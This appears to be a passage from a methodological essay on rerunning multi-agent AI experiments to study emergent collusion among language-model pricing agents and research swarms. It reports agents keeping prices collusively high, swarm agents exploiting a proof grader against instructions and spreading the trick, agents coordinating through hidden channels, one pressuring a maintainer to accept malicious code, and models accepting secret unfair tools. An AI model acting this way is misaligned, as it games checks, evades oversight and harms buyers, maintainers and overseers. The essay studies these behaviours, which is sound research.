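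In one test, agents could bid points for the complete log. Colluders bid 7.2 on average, fresh agents bid 10.8, and agents whose history was cut off just before the collusion bid 6.8. Because bids were already low before the collusion, something in the earlier rewarded play must have lowered them. Comparing only colluders with fresh agents would have wrongly suggested that collusion made agents care less about evidence.

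### Two markets where the design failed

Cahyono tried the same method in two markets with GPT-6-Luna and couldn't interpret the results, because fresh agents had no competitive default.

In the first experiment, two agents set prices in Calvano's market, using prompts from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Cahyono defined collusion as both prices lying between about 1.70 and 2.32, a band around the monopoly price of 1.93. Collusion formed in three of five markets. He then compared the next ten rounds of these three markets, 30 rounds in total, under three conditions. Both prices stayed in the band in all 30 rounds when both agents kept their memories, in 9 when he replaced one agent, and in 1 when he replaced both.

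After the replacement, prices left the band by rising above the monopoly level, because the fresh agents opened near the price ceiling in their instructions. Buyers would have been worse off, even though someone reading only those figures would conclude that replacement ends collusion.

The second pilot was a market with five buyers and five sellers, who could chat with one another and were under pressure from a simulated chief executive to raise margins. Only one of five sessions was trading clearly above the competitive price of $90 at the branch point. After the branch, every arm stayed at its last price for ten rounds, even when the sellers' memories and chat were wiped. The wiped sellers could still read their shared history in the public record of past trades, and they matched the prices there. Each seller had only one item to sell per round and so could not gain by undercutting, which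 meant that nothing would have pushed a high price back down.

Both problems would have shown up in a small test, run before the main experiment, that put fresh agents in the market under the final conditions and tracked prices.

### How far the result reaches

The models ran at temperature 1.0 without a fixed seed, so resuming the same transcript twice could give different results, and most arms resumed each transcript only once. The experiment can therefore estimate averages over the 15 pairs, but not what a particular pair would have done without the change. Li and colleagues measured this chance variation in their Werewolf experiment by running every unchanged control twice.

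Selecting pairs that colluded quickly also limits the results, as do the ceilings in DeepSeek and Gemini. The experiment has a single author, who used an AI coding assistant to extend the software, write the analysis code and draft the text. The code and the record of every run are public, so others can check the numbers without repeating the experiment.

The main results all come from one coding task, and a pilot on a second task only partly matches them. In the pilot, GPT-6-Luna agents answered questions by searching a database, and five of eight pairs began to collude. These pairs colluded in 12 of 25 episodes after the reward stopped without an announcement, compared with 11 of 20 when it continued, and colluders beside a newcomer still accepted in 25 of 50 verdicts. But telling the pairs that the reward had stopped reduced collusion to 1 of 25 episodes, compared with 56% on the coding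 task. Five pairs is a small sample, but the difference is large and concerns the most striking of the main findings. Whether an announcement works seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

The form of memory may matter even more. Cahyono's agents reread their entire history before every reply. Many deployed agents keep only summaries or look up selected notes, and a summary might drop the reasoning that sustained the collusion or reduce that reasoning to a firm rule. We also can't infer from these results what would happen if a company trained a model on these transcripts. The collusion would then be partly in the weights, and wiping the context might no longer remove it.

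### Implanting a plan in a pricing agent

Fish and colleagues had already used restarts in 2024 to study the narrower question of whether fear of a price war leads pricing agents to keep prices high.

Fish and colleagues used GPT-4 to set both firms' prices in Calvano's market. Before each round, each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 previous rounds, as well as two files it had written for itself, one for plans and one for insights. The researchers ran 21 markets of 300 rounds with each of two prompts, both of which included an instruction to maximize long-run profit. P1 also included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, while P2 included a statement that a firm usually sells more when it charges less than its competitor. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts, and were higher with P1.

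P1 agents also wrote more often about avoiding price wars, but such sentences might accompany high prices without affecting them. Fish and colleagues tested this with a method they call implantation. They restored each of the 42 markets to its state at the start of each round from 2 to 13, replaced one agent's plans with one of three sentences about avoiding a price war, and erased its insights so that they couldn't contradict the new plan. The agent then set one price. Doing this for both agents gave 3,024 prices (3 sentences × 42 markets × 2 agents × 12 rounds). They repeated the procedure with four sentences about undercutting the competitor, which gave 4,032 more.

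| Implanted plan | Average change in price | With P1 | With P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

The competitive price in this market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92, so each plan moved prices by a little under a tenth of the difference between the two.

Fish and colleagues compared prices in the edited reruns with prices in the original runs, and did not do any unchanged reruns. This is less of a problem than if they had picked runs because of how they ended, since they used every market and every round from 2 to 13. But they made the restarts eight months or more after the original runs, and the edit also erased the insights, so a change in price could have come from the delay or from the missing insights.

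Comparing the two sets of implanted sentences largely resolves this objection. With both sets, the agents lost their insights, and the researchers restarted them in the same months and compared the resulting prices with the same original prices. Only the implanted text differed, and average prices differed by 0.077. This is convincing evidence that the agents acted on the content of the plans.

The experiment doesn't show how much each plan did by itself. If erasing the insights alone raised prices by 0.03, the price-war sentences would have raised them by only 0.009, and the undercutting sentences would have lowered them by more than the measured drop. An arm with a neutral plan and no insights would separate the effects of the plans from the effect of erasing the insights. A separate test suggests that losing the insights does little to stop an agent from finding a profitable price. With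 a single seller, GPT-4 reached the monopoly price in all 12 runs without its insights, in 11 of 12 without its plans, and in 6 of 12 without either. One part of the memory could largely replace another, as with Cahyono's DeepSeek agents.

The reported p-values, below 0.0001 for both averages, are probably too small. The statistical test treats thousands of prices as independent, but they come from 42 markets, and each original price serves as the control for several implanted sentences.

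Fish and colleagues conclude that their agents keep prices high partly because of worries about price wars, but they measured only an agent's next price after giving it such a worry early in the run. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war. To test whether the worry sustains high prices, a researcher could restart the run from round 200, replace any sentences about price wars with neutral ones, let both agents continue for 50 rounds, and compare the prices with those in an unchanged rerun.

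### What later work found

The high prices persisted with a newer model, at least in this kind of market. Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 runs with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and the average price was 1.79. They report implantation results only for GPT-4.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran the same market with DeepSeek-V3.1. P1 again led to higher prices than P2, but prices were lower overall, and the average price with P2 was below the competitive price. P1 agents also wrote most of the sentences about avoiding price wars. Garra did not repeat the implantation because it would have cost too much, so the link between these sentences and higher prices is again only a correlation.

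One of Garra's results conflicts with the original account. Fish and colleagues found that P1 agents followed their competitor's last price more closely than P2 agents did, and took this as a sign that stronger reward and punishment supported P1's higher prices. In Garra's runs, P2 agents responded more strongly, but P1 prices were still higher. How strongly agents respond to their competitor's last price is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the difference between the prompts.

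Garra also tested a penalty that grew with past overcharging. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, it lowered the average price for P1 from 0.57 to 0.08. Cahyono's unexplained penalty had a much smaller effect. Timing may partly explain the difference, since Garra's agents faced the penalty in new markets, while Cahyono's had already learned to collude. However, the games and penalties are too different to compare directly, and Garra used only seven runs per condition. Saving some of Garra's unpenalized markets at round 200 and continuing them with the penalty would test whether timing matters.

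Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found prices 22% above the competitive level when two identical patient agents competed. These agents also explained their prices by saying they needed to avoid a price war. Keppo and colleagues explicitly decline to treat such explanations as evidence of the mechanism, which is the right choice when there has been no intervention on the text.

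How a firm sets up such agents also affects whether they keep prices high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where all buyers go to the cheaper firm. Agents that saw the raw price history, including the rival's prices, and chose one price each round could sustain high prices, as in Fish's experiment. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and from time to time chose probabilities for different prices, moved towards the competitive level. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the summary may not be the cause of the lower prices. A rerun could test the summary's effect by restoring a pair of agents that already charges high prices and replacing only the raw history with a summary.

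## What reruns cost and how to spend a fixed budget

Garra left out the implantation test because it would have cost too much, and cost is probably one reason so few researchers have rerun whole groups. The cost depends mainly on how late the restarts branch off and how long the researcher follows them.

### The cost of branching

Let T be the cost of one complete run. Suppose a researcher runs S groups up to a branch point at fraction f of the run, then restarts each group R times in each of K arms and follows every restart to the end. The cost is

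SfT + SKR(1 − f)T

The first term covers reaching the branch points, and the second covers the restarts. If the same number of groups ran from the beginning, the total would be SKRT.

With 10 groups, 4 arms, 3 reruns per arm and a branch point at 70% of the run, branching takes 7T + 36T = 43T, compared with 120T for full runs. If the researcher follows each restart for only a tenth of a run, the total falls to 7T + 12T = 19T. Finishing the 10 original runs to see which groups end up colluding adds 3T to either total.

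The saving shrinks as the branch point moves earlier. With a branch at 20% of the run, the same design takes 2T + 96T = 98T. Finding out what started a behaviour therefore tends to use more of the budget than finding out what keeps it going, because it requires an early branch. The hypothetical search through four checkpoints, with 20 restarts from each, would take 20 × (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2)T = 40T before the researcher had narrowed down the stretch where collusion became likely.

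The formula is correct only if every round takes the same amount of compute, which isn't true for language-model agents that reread their whole history before each reply, as Cahyono's did. If the compute for a round grows in proportion to the length of the history, the last 30% of the rounds use 51% of a run's compute (1 − 0.7²), and the 43T design takes about 66T. Many systems can reduce this by storing the model's calculations for the shared history.

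Reaching the branch point also uses part of the budget, which weakens the earlier argument for using many states with one rerun each. With the spreads assumed there, a budget of 43T covers 22 states with one rerun per arm, 13 with two, or 10 with three, and the standard error is between 0.09 and 0.10 for all three options.

### Stopping before a slow effect appears

The 19T design can miss any effect that takes longer than a tenth of a run. In the markets of Keppo and colleagues, which ran for up to 1,000 rounds, prices took 195 rounds on average to count as settled with two patient language-model sellers, and 542 with four. Prices counted as settled once all of them had been within 5% of the lowest for 100 rounds in a row, so they had come together at about round 95 with two sellers and round 442 with four. Following each market for 100 rounds would have shown this happening with two sellers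 but not with four.

Stopping early can also make a temporary effect look permanent. For example, a short follow-up of Calvano's separated pairs would have missed their return to high prices.

As a precaution, the researcher can run all the restarts from two of the ten states to the end, which raises the total from 19T to 23.8T. If the gap between the arms in these restarts is still changing after a tenth of a run, the other restarts are too short. The researcher should therefore save the state at the end of every short restart, so that extending it takes only the extra rounds. Extending all of them to the end would bring the total to 43T, the same as planning full restarts from the beginning. Any extension should cover every arm, not just the ones that look promising.

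Keppo and colleagues saved time in another way, by ending each run as soon as prices had settled. This works well for measuring whether and how fast sellers coordinate, but it can't show whether they would have kept the same price for the remaining rounds.

### What a run costs in a small simulated world

Training small agents used to be slow mainly because the simulated world ran on a CPU and the agents' networks ran on a GPU, so data had to keep moving between the two. JAX, a programming library from Google, lets researchers put both on the GPU and run thousands of copies of the world at once.

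*JaxMARL* (2023) brought this to multi-agent training. It reported training up to 14 times faster than popular alternatives, and up to 12,500 times faster when many training runs shared the chip. The second figure is more relevant to reruns, because they are separate training runs that can be done in parallel. Parallel games that train the *same* agents still count as one run.

Later simulators model situations closer to cooperation and collusion. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers nine simulated social dilemmas. Training was at least 50 times faster than in Melting Pot 2.0, an older suite of such games, on a machine with 14 processors and one GPU. In the trading simulation *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025), the speedup grew with the number of learning agents. It was 5 to 35 times with one agent of each type and 200 to 240 times with ten.

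Reported speed-ups depend heavily on what is being compared. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a strategy-game simulator that advances 42.8 million turns a second on one GPU, about 4,900 times the peak speed of an earlier simulator on an ordinary processor. When both ran on the same processor, the new one was 78 times faster, so the rest of the gain came from the hardware. *PowerMarketJax* (2026), which simulates electricity markets with up to 1,200 households, runs the same code on both kinds of chip and finds the GPU 2.3 to 22 times faster. Even that comparison leaves out the time the agents spend learning. *NetForge RL* (2026), a simulator for cyber defence, warns that some speed figures count a separate step for each agent, which multiplies the reported speed by the number of agents.

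Fast simulators also leave things out. JaxMARL's version of a popular StarCraft benchmark only approximates the original and doesn't use the game's engine. Guo and colleagues changed the layouts of the Melting Pot games, and their agents see a grid of numbers. The fast version of NetForge RL runs about 250,000 steps a second on a laptop processor, compared with about 144 for the full version, but only the full version produces the text of security alerts. If agents coordinate through something that a fast simulator omits, reruns in that simulator won't reveal the cause.

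JAX also requires the size of every list of numbers to be set before the program starts, as *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026) explains. A researcher who wants agents to join midway would therefore have to reserve empty places for them.

### What a run costs with language models

A full run of 1,000 rounds took Keppo and colleagues 48 to 72 hours, because the agents have to reason about every price. On one such set-up, the 43T design would take 86 to 129 days, the 19T design 38 to 57, and 120 full runs 240 to 360. Using more machines would shorten the wait without lowering the total cost. Their 100 actual runs took 2,235 hours in total, or about 22 hours each, because of early stopping.

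Those models' weights stayed fixed. When the weights change, the researcher also pays for training. Public cost figures for reinforcement learning on the largest models are hard to find, but *Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports how much text was used to train a small one. Training two agents, both running on a model with 4 billion parameters, to solve maths problems together took between 418 and 703 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), depending on the training method.

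At 703 million tokens a run, the 43T design would need about 30 billion tokens, and 120 full runs would need about 84 billion. The compute per token rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same experiment on a model 100 times larger would take about 100 times as much compute. For large models, I think the realistic options are a few short branches from late in training, or reruns that don't change the weights.

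### Screening many changes, then confirming a few

Suppose a researcher has 12 changes that might end collusion. Testing all of them against an unchanged control, with 10 states, 3 reruns per arm and a branch point at 70%, takes 7T + 117T = 124T.

Screening first uses less of the budget. With one rerun per arm, all 12 changes and the control take 7T + 39T = 46T. The researcher then retests the two changes with the largest effects, along with a new control, on 10 new states with 3 reruns per arm. This takes another 34T, for a total of 80T.

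The researcher mainly risks missing small effects. Under the same assumed spreads, a change that lowers collusion by 15 percentage points would fail to reach the top two about a third of the time, even if the other 11 changes did nothing. Chance also affects which changes reach the top two, so only the second set of reruns gives a fair estimate of their effects.

Screening one change at a time also misses causes that can substitute for each other, like the channel and the record in the earlier example. To catch these, the researcher can make about half of the changes in each rerun, choosing a different half every time. Each rerun then provides information about all 12 changes. In 130 reruns, each change would be present in about 65 and absent in about 65, instead of 10 and 10. However, the measured effect of each change is an average over many combinations of the others, and there are usually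 too few reruns to tell which combinations matter.

### Using logged runs to choose the tests

A researcher who already has logs of many runs can use them to decide what to test. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CAMO*, automate this for simulations with language-model agents. Their system first turns the logs into measurable factors, such as ratios and averages, and keeps a factor only if it helps predict the outcome. It then draws a graph of which factors seem to cause which. Logs alone often can't settle the direction of a link, so the system ranks the unsettled links by

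importance × (uncertainty + β × instability)

Importance is how much the link matters for the outcome. Instability is how often the link changes direction when the system repeats the analysis on part of the data, and β is its weight in the score. Ignoring instability, a link with importance 0.5 and uncertainty 0.8 scores 0.40, so the system tests it before a link with importance 0.9 and uncertainty 0.2, which scores 0.18. Testing the second link would probably only confirm what the logs already show.

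The system tests the links at the top of the list with paired reruns that share a saved state and seeds. If a link's effect is consistent, that link becomes a fixed part of the graph, and the analysis starts again.

Yu and colleagues tried this on three outcomes in two simulated societies: coordination, polarization and the spread of inflammatory messages. For each outcome, they prepared 12 interventions, many of them deliberately weak or irrelevant. On average, three of the system's five highest-ranked interventions worked, compared with between 1.3 and 2.5 for the best competing method.

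Testing only those five would leave out 7 of the 12 arms, but it would also miss any effective interventions ranked lower. This evaluation measures the quality of the ranking and doesn't show how much testing it would save. The ranking came from the finished graph, which already included the results of the paired reruns. The analysis used between 350,000 and 1 million tokens per trial, and the simulations added 200,000 to 400,000 for each major loop.

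The paired reruns were worth running. In a simulated delivery service where Yu and colleagues knew the true causes, leaving out these reruns doubled the errors in the graph from 5 to 10.

An analysis of logs can't show whether a condition affects collusion if that condition was the same in every run. For example, if every logged run had a private channel, the channel can't correlate with collusion, and the analysis will give it no importance however much collusion depends on it. The researcher should therefore add such conditions to the list by hand.

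### Replaying one decision

When the question is about a single message, the researcher can branch the conversation just before it. Chen and colleagues do this thousands of times during training. One agent writes a plan and the other uses it to write the answer. The method freezes the conversation at one of these steps, has the same model write several alternative messages, and finishes the conversation from each. A message's credit is its final score minus the average score of the alternatives.

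Chen and colleagues compared their method with two standard methods, each of which runs eight full conversations, or 16 messages, per problem. Their method writes two plans and four answers to each plan, which gives eight scored answers from 10 messages. If a plan and an answer take the same amount of compute, the cost formula with S = 2, f = 0.5 and four restarts gives 5T instead of 8T, or 63% as much. In practice, the method used 418 million tokens, 68% of what one standard method used and 59% of what the other did.

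It also trained better agents. On a set of hard maths problems, they solved 82.8%, compared with 74.5% and 69.3% for the standard methods.

Because the agents' weights stay frozen during these short replays, a replay shows how a message affected the current answer, but not how learning from it changed the agents' later behaviour. The conversations also had only two steps. In a long pricing game, replaying one price to the end of the run takes as much compute as any other restart from that point, and stopping after a few rounds again risks missing slow effects.

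### Predicting which event to replay

In a long log, the researcher may not know which event to replay. Trying every edit on every event takes one rerun per combination, so a log with 50 events and 3 possible edits for each needs 150 reruns, not counting repeats.

In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) trained a small statistical model to predict what replays would show. They removed one event at a time from many logs and replayed each log without it to measure the event's effect. From these measurements, the model learned to rank events by 13 features, including an event's position in the flow of messages, whether it stored something in memory, and whether the agents disagreed. It can rank the events in a new log within milliseconds, without any reruns.

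The model's five choices included 93% of the events that replay ranked highest, on types of log it had not seen in training. A method that used 11.8 replays per log found 91%. Five events chosen at random included 45%, so many of the logs must have been short. Ranking events saves the most replays when the log is long, but the evidence for long logs is weaker. Cha and colleagues trained a similar model on logs in which people had marked the decisive mistake. Its first choice was right in 37% of the computer-generated logs, which averaged about 9 steps, and in 24% of the hand-made logs, which averaged about 52.

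The method also assumes that a replay always gives the same result, which is rarely true of language models. It covers only the removal of events, and most of its logs came from adapted question-and-answer datasets. If two messages can substitute for each other, its training data would lead it to rank both low. Cha and colleagues accept that actual replays do better when the budget is large. I would use the predictions to decide which events to rerun first, but would not treat a high rank as evidence of a cause.

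### From small groups to large ones

The most tempting way to save money is to experiment on two agents and assume that the result holds for many. Keppo and colleagues give a good reason to be careful. They ran markets with two to five patient sellers and compared all the prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two. But more sellers also means a lower competitive price. If the rest of their demand formula stays the same, it implies the prices in the third column:

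| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Increase over 1.47 | Increase over own competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

In both comparisons, the increase is largest with three sellers and then falls. Someone who had tested only two and three sellers would have predicted even higher prices with four. The corrected figures also make the larger groups look less competitive than the original figures do. The five sellers had not settled after 1,000 rounds, so their price might still have changed.

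Whether Q-learning programs collude can also depend on the number of firms. The setting that led two of Han's programs to collude produced hardly any collusion among three. Collusion among Calvano's programs weakened more gradually as firms were added, so someone who tested only a small market could at least have predicted that programs in larger ones would collude too.

There is better evidence that results carry over from one model to another. Keppo and colleagues report that their main findings also held with GPT-5-mini. When they replaced one of two sellers with a model less than half its size, prices settled at 21% above the competitive level instead of 22%, but took more than twice as long to get there. A cheaper model may therefore reach the same result with longer runs, though this isn't guaranteed. Chen and colleagues' method had a large advantage on hard maths problems, but it disappeared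 with a slightly smaller model from an older series. With that model, their method solved 63.6% of the problems, while the standard methods solved 64.7% and 63.8%.

Most of this evidence is about how much agents collude, while a rerun measures how much a change affects collusion. Either finding could carry over to a different setup without the other. Replacing one agent removes half of the group's shared history in a pair, but very little in a group of a hundred. Keppo and colleagues tested differences in patience and access to data only in pairs, so their results don't show whether one impatient seller would have the same effect among five.

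I would screen changes in small groups and keep enough of the budget to test the best one or two at the group size of interest. If the agents are small networks, the fast simulators make these larger tests practical. With language models, the larger groups can easily take most of the budget. Keppo and colleagues' 30 runs with three to five sellers took 1,184 of their 2,235 hours.

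## What to do when the run cannot be repeated

Reruns that need fewer resources don't help a researcher who has no saved state to restart from. Often the researcher has only a log of something surprising, and the first task is to work out how much they can learn from it.

### An exploit that spread through a shared library

In September 2026, six researchers at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They had wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates, so they asked 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately, and read a shared library to which the platform added every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade any attempt to bypass the checker.

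According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had legitimately solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then found that the grader let it redefine the symbols in a conjecture, which made the conjecture trivially true without changing its text. Within 27 minutes, the agents had used this exploit to get the other 34 problems marked as solved. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that 9% of the agents used the exploit without hesitating, 5% hesitated and then used it, 24% refused and protested, and 62% never noticed it.

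The log is good evidence of how the trick spread. Agents looking for good technique in the library found the fraudulent proofs, worked out the trick, and copied it into their own reference files. Later, agents also passed it on in messages.

It is weaker evidence that the library *caused* the others to cheat. All the agents ran on the same model and faced the same grader, and they may have been running out of problems they could solve honestly. Some of those who read about the exploit might have found it themselves a few minutes later. The agents who searched the library may also have been more willing to cheat already, because they were stuck.

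The agents that changed their minds gave reasons. One wrote that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff", because other agents' exploits had passed. Others had lost problems to agents that cheated, since each problem closed permanently after the first accepted proof. But every accepted exploit entered the library, went unpunished and closed a problem at the same time, so the log can't show which of these changed the agents' minds.

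The Next Web also claims that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating. The log gives little support for this claim, because it comes from a run in which the agents could communicate. Without the library, the exploit might have stayed with one agent.

The 14% figure is also a poor estimate of the share of agents willing to cheat, because most did not learn of the exploit before the problems ran out. Of the 38 that did, 14 (37%) cheated.

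The case was not a single accident. The Next Web reports that the behaviour reproduced across independent runs, though without saying how many. If those runs all had the same library, grader and rules, they show that this combination tends to produce cheating, but not which part is responsible. To find out, a researcher would have to restart the swarm from just before the first exploit passed:

| Question | Change in the rerun |
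|---|---|
| Did the library spread the exploit? | Accept the exploits but keep them out of the library |
| Did agents cheat because they were losing problems? | Keep each problem open after the first accepted proof |
| Did the lack of punishment matter? | Withdraw credit for each exploit a few minutes after it passes |
| Would another agent have found the exploit? | Suspend prover-theta |
| Did the protests slow the spread? | Withhold the protesters' posts and messages |

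The library and the private messages may substitute for each other, so the first question also needs an arm that blocks both. A good placebo would hide the same number of genuine proofs. The swarm should also have enough problems to last the whole follow-up.

### Why real incidents can't be restored

The DeepMind swarm ran on a closed platform, so its developers could try these reruns if they saved enough data. Incidents that involve the outside world are harder to rerun. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review by Anderson (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026), discusses several. In one, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face and coordinated through filenames in a package manager, a program for distributing software. In another, copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories during a test, and one copy pressured a software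 maintainer to accept malicious code.

Anderson does not discuss reruns, but the details of these cases show why nobody could recreate them exactly. The maintainer now knows what happened, and public repositories keep changing. OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without noticing what it was, so part of the state was lost. Many details of the models were also unclear at the time of the review, including how much safety training they had received.

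A researcher could simulate the incident in a closed environment. But Anderson suspects that the spread of ideas through real swarms is hard to simulate, because the experimenter has to choose ideas that would really emerge and catch on. So if nothing spreads in the simulation, that is weak evidence that nothing would have spread in the original.

The Hugging Face logs have the same weakness as the DeepMind log. Anderson thinks agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, agents that used it would have behaved worse than the others even if the board had no influence on them.

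### Starting new groups

The most direct alternative is a fresh-start comparison, which requires a working copy of the environment but no saved state.

Keppo and colleagues used this design to test whether differences between two pricing agents prevent high prices. In one condition, they instructed one agent to care only about immediate profit. In another, they hid the rival's past prices from one agent. They ran each condition ten times with a DeepSeek model and five times with GPT-5-mini, in a market with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92:

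| Pair of agents | Average price, DeepSeek | Average price, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, both see the rival's prices | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Both patient, one can't see the rival's prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Prices varied so little between runs of the same condition that five or ten runs are enough to establish that both differences lower the price. The GPT-5-mini results are less reassuring than the DeepSeek results, because prices stayed above the monopoly level in all three conditions. Restricting one firm's data would therefore not have made this market competitive. Which of the two differences lowered the price more also depended on the model.

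Keppo and colleagues conclude that policies limiting the data competitors share could help curb collusion. But their agents had unequal data from the first round, so the experiment can't show whether hiding data would lower prices that are already high. A researcher could test this by letting pairs of patient agents settle at a price of 1.80 and then removing the rival's prices from one agent's context.

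Fresh starts are better than branches for measuring how often a behaviour arises, because each new group has its own history. If a behaviour arises in 1% of groups, it takes about 300 new groups to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it doesn't appear in 100 groups, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

These numbers cannot be reached in markets that take two days to run, but they are easy to reach when the behaviour is a single decision near the beginning. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents a secret advantage in two games and counted how many accepted. The games were Liar's Bar, a card game of bluffing, and Cleanup, in which players collect apples that grow only if somebody keeps a shared river clean. The advantage was either a private channel with one other player or a set of hints for two partners.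 In the offer, they told agents that the advantage was secret and unfair to the other players.

They made each offer 500 times to small models and 100 times to larger ones. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. Zeng and Rudzicz then offered the same tools in neutral words:

| | Channel, unfairness stated | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, unfairness stated | Hints, neutral wording |
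|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |

The wording clearly affects the decision, but the neutral offer both changes the tone and leaves out information, so an agent that accepts it may not realize that the tool is unfair. Another control, which offers a fair tool to every player, helps to interpret the refusals. Qwen always accepted the fair tools, so something in the unfair offer probably led it to refuse. Claude refused the fair tools too, so its refusals are weak evidence of a concern for fairness.

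Researchers also have to measure acceptance separately from collusion, because a partner can refuse. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the hints, but only 3% of these offers led to an alliance. It nearly always chose Claude as its partner, and Claude always refused.

To see what agents do with the tools, Zeng and Rudzicz had small models play sequences of 50 games of Liar's Bar and offered them a tool at game 20. The control was the same stretch of games in sequences without a tool. Alliance members coordinated against the other players and opened lasting gaps in the scores, but the experiment used only three seeds. It would have been better to split each sequence at game 20 into two branches, one with the tool and one without, than to start each arm afresh. Both branches would then have shared the earlier games, so those games could not have contributed to the gap.

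### The same seeds in every condition

A fresh-start comparison can still expose both arms to some of the same chance events. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents try to avoid running out of energy. Every word an agent generates uses energy, and larger models use more per word. Each day, an agent can answer an exam question to earn energy, give energy to another agent, or do nothing. An agent with no energy stops until another agent gives it some.

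Hansen and colleagues ran every condition for 30 days with the same five seeds. The seeds fixed the questions on offer each day, so no condition could look better just by getting easier questions. The models' replies could still vary.

Hansen and colleagues gave the agents one of two goals, to maximize their own energy or the total energy of the group. With the first goal, nobody donated. With the second, one of the small agents used 29% of its actions to donate, and almost all donations went to reviving the two larger models, which kept running out of energy. Donating sometimes caused the donors to run out too. When the researchers removed the extra charge for larger models, no agent ran out and donations stopped, even with the group goal.

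Another of their findings shows where fresh starts can mislead. Each day began with a discussion in which the agents recommended actions to each other. If two agents chose the same question, they had to split the reward, so Hansen and colleagues counted these collisions as a measure of poor coordination:

| Condition | Collisions per run, own-energy goal | Collisions per run, group goal |
|---|---|---|
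| Standard | 12.8 | 8.6 |
| No discussion | 21.0 | 21.4 |
| Discussion, but no extra charge for larger models | 19.2 | 20.0 |

They conclude from the first two rows that discussion is vital to coordination. But the third row has almost as many collisions as the second, even though those agents could still talk. Discussion uses energy, so without it the larger models stayed active for longer, and more agents were choosing from the same 12 questions each day. This crowding may have caused much of the increase in collisions in the second row.

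A rerun could separate the two effects. A researcher would save the society every morning and run the same day twice, once with the discussion and once without. Both runs would begin with the same agents active and the same energy levels, so the difference in collisions would measure the discussion's effect that day. The fresh starts are also useful because they show what happens overall to a society that never has discussions.

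### Dividing the credit from a log

If new runs are impossible as well, a researcher can try to calculate each agent's contribution from the log. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) describes a method for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The method builds a structural causal model, which is a set of equations for how the agents' actions, the environment and the rewards affect one another. It uses the equations to predict what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, then combines the predictions into Shapley values. An agent's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join the group.

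Suppose two pricing agents together earn 10 more than they would under competition. The researcher wants to know how much of this is due to each, and so needs to know what would happen if a program that always charges the competitive price replaced one or both of them:

| Agents present | Extra profit |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 4 |
| B only | 2 |
| Both | 10 |

If A joins first, it adds 4, and B then adds 6. If B joins first, it adds 2, and A then adds 8. A's Shapley value is (4 + 8)/2 = 6, and B's is (6 + 2)/2 = 4. Shapley values always add up to the total, which here is 10. Of that total, 4 arises only when both agents are present, and each agent's value includes half of it. Weinberg reports a separate measure of such joint effects because they can't be seen from the Shapley values alone.

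Only the last row of the table comes from the log. The causal model has to predict the others, and the result depends heavily on these predictions. If B alone would really have earned 8 instead of the predicted 2, A's value falls to (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and B's rises to (8 + 6)/2 = 7. B then gets the larger share of the blame instead of A, even though the log is the same.

In the DeepMind swarm, prover-theta would be responsible for most of the 34 false proofs if no other agent would have found the exploit, but for few of them if another agent would have found it five minutes later. Any method of dividing responsibility among the agents therefore has to assume what the others would have done.

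Weinberg reports that the calculation takes an average of 0.79 seconds per dataset on an ordinary processor and that its attributions hardly vary. Stable attributions can still be inaccurate, because a wrong causal model can give the same wrong answer every time.

With 100 agents, there are too many combinations to evaluate, so researchers estimate Shapley values from a random sample of them. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) estimates a value for each action in simulations with thousands of actions, then adds up the values to show when an extreme event originated, which agents contributed, and what kinds of action mattered.

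Analyzing only some of the agents saves effort but is riskier. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that attributions from small panels of highly visible agents disagree with attributions from the full system. Rescaling the small panel is guaranteed to fix this only for linear measures, such as a total over all agents, and it failed for all three nonlinear measures tested. An analysis of only the swarm's most prominent cheaters and protesters could have the same problem.

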